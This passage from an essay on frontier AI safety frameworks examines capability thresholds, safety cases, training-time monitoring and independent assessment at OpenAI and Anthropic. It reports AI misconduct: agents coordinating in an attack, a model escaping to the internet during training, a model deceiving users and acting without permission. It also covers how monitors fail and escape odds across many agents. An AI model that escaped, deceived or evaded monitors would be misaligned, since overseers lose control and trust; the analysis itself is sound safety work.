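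The thresholds match in some places. For biology and chemistry, the second and third tiers use almost exactly the same wording as High and Critical, so findings can transfer directly. For cyber offence, the second tier requires uplift to small organisations, which is not in the definition of High. On a strict reading, a model below High would also be below this tier, but a High model might not have reached it.

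The loss of control category is harder to translate. A model reaches its second tier if it works roughly as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. If both conditions are necessary, a model could greatly speed up AI research but stay below the tier because monitors still catch it. A finding of "below tier 2" would then not show that the model is below High in self-improvement.

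### From single models to their surroundings

The *Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical capability, and calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reported that another version was in preparation.

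By then OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads but allowed some training and evaluation under the strictest of its new security requirements. OpenAI did not say in the August post whether those requirements were the Critical standard the framework had called for.

The announced changes altered which safeguards a finding requires and when, but not the definitions of High and Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a model below Critical mainly needed safeguards against misuse before deployment. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for every model "of Sol capability or higher". An old finding of "not Critical" keeps its meaning, so a GSN goal that states it still holds, but a GSN strategy can no longer use it to argue that monitoring during training is unnecessary.

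"Sol capability" is also a new category, which OpenAI defines by an example. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR scored cheating, so engineers need to know which measure decides whether another model belongs in the category.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were assumed to be isolated from one another acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the single agent was the wrong unit of analysis. This matters for a threshold because if one agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment, a test of that agent will probably find nothing. If 1,000 such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. An agent that succeeds can also tell the others how, if it can send messages.

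OpenAI has since expanded what it assesses. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents that should be out of reach. The August post describes monitors that examine an agent's full sequence of actions, including tool use. They begin with classifiers that analyse the model's activations, a kind of monitor that Duan found often deteriorates after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so OpenAI would need to retest these classifiers during a training run as well as before it. The whole monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors.

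Anthropic's August Risk Report assesses the finished model and, in separate sections, sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluations. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents involving its models.

### Safety cases for training and reviews between stages

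On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star". It thinks matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

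The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should prevent training from rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

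Thezvi welcomed the list but criticised one of its categories. He wants a misalignment incident to include any attempt or intention to misbehave, even if a safeguard blocks it. This would affect the incident counts in a safety case. If a model tried to escape 40 times and the sandbox stopped 39 of the attempts, there would be 40 incidents under his definition but only one under the narrower definition. Under the narrower definition, a better sandbox would make the model look better aligned. Thezvi also worries about arguments that list the risks one by one. Like the robot's assumption that its hazard log is complete, these arguments can fail if a risk is missing from the list.

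In the same week, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. Neither problem is a Tracked Category, so the published capability thresholds cover only some of the concepts OpenAI uses to decide on releases.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes because it has less confidence that the model is aligned. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees can later give the model access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI then relies more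 on alignment, system-level protection and live monitoring.

A finding that a model is safe enough for research does not apply to internal use, because the context is different even if the model's weights and every definition stay the same. The finding can also be wrong for research itself. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

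The *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate rules for revising the framework and for updating the reports on individual models. OpenAI must assess the framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It updates a model's report under much the same general condition as in the EU Code of Practice. The framework's examples are further training that changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

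Those examples don't include a changed definition, although the general condition is broad enough to cover one. OpenAI could connect the two procedures with the trigger suggested for the delivery company. Whenever OpenAI publishes a change to a risk tier, somebody would check each current model report that cites the tier and record whether the report's conclusion still holds.

Other developers have parts of this process. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. At Google DeepMind, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews a response plan. These rules specify who must approve what, but not what happens to an earlier finding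 when a threshold changes.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers rely on the reputation of safety cases without using enough of the method. The literature on frontier models justifies safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If it leaves out the techniques those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

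They compare AI models with aircraft to support their main complaint, that this literature leaves the safety case until after development. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the corresponding decisions would include changing the training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read. They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

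The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise partly answers their criticism. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case can start early. Their *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes decisions to develop a model, and defines development as design, training, fine-tuning and the application of safeguards. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment but say that their framework could also inform decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues find these passages too brief. They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues propose, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

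OpenAI's 2026 documents address some of this criticism, intentionally or not. They move the safety argument earlier, into training, and include rollback, approval and investigation. The objection to separate stages still applies unless a reviewer considers the model's whole history when it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's point about unexpected complexity is a good reason not to expect the precision of an aircraft safety case. But it also makes early work on hazards more important, because a team can't maintain definitions that it first writes down just before a release.

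Greenblatt, another critic of these safety cases, makes a more basic objection. He thinks that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism describes what engineers call paper safety, a document that merely approves a decision already made. Their reply fairly describes the method at its best, but the incentive to justify such decisions remains. If an employee has to explain why a changed threshold has "no impact" a week before a release, they are under pressure to find a reason.

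### What the companies publish

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is probably the closest public equivalent to a versioned safety case. It opens with a list of changes to the policy since the previous report. The misalignment part contains definitions, eight numbered claims and a section on limitations. Claim 3, that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, has four sub-claims. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, serves the same purpose as the robot's assumption A1.

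Claim 3.1 of the report relies on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. That experience supports the claim only if the earlier assessments would have counted the same behaviour as misalignment. To check this, a reader would need to know which definition each assessment used and which assessments Anthropic reread after the definition changed.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published successive versions of a safety case together with an impact analysis of the changes between them. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy and see that a threshold has changed, but they can't trace which claims and test results the change affected or read why the developer left the others alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does something similar for the company's plans, keeping the full wording of former goals with the date of each version and what happened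 to it. For instance, readers can still see what the company promised about testing its safeguards before it declared that goal complete in October 2026. The same format would suit retired thresholds.

Some details have to stay private because knowing exactly which attacks a monitor misses would help an attacker, but independent assessors can read material that the public can't. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports, and that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from them but can't ask it to remove a finding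 merely because it is unfavourable. He also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### A proposal for a different measure

OpenAI has also proposed a more radical change. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th one after reading those before it, then

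$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

A limit on perplexity would not depend on anyone's definition of a cyberattack or a novice. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has $8^{0.8}$, or about 5.3, and looks better even though both predict the passage equally well. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model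 could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

To apply old findings to limits on scores such as perplexity, developers would need bridging statements that link scores to abilities, such as "no model with a perplexity above 6 on this text can help a novice make a biological weapon". They would have to repeat the tests behind each statement whenever a new way of using models let a model with the same score do more. Outsiders can't yet check even the scores, because OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code.
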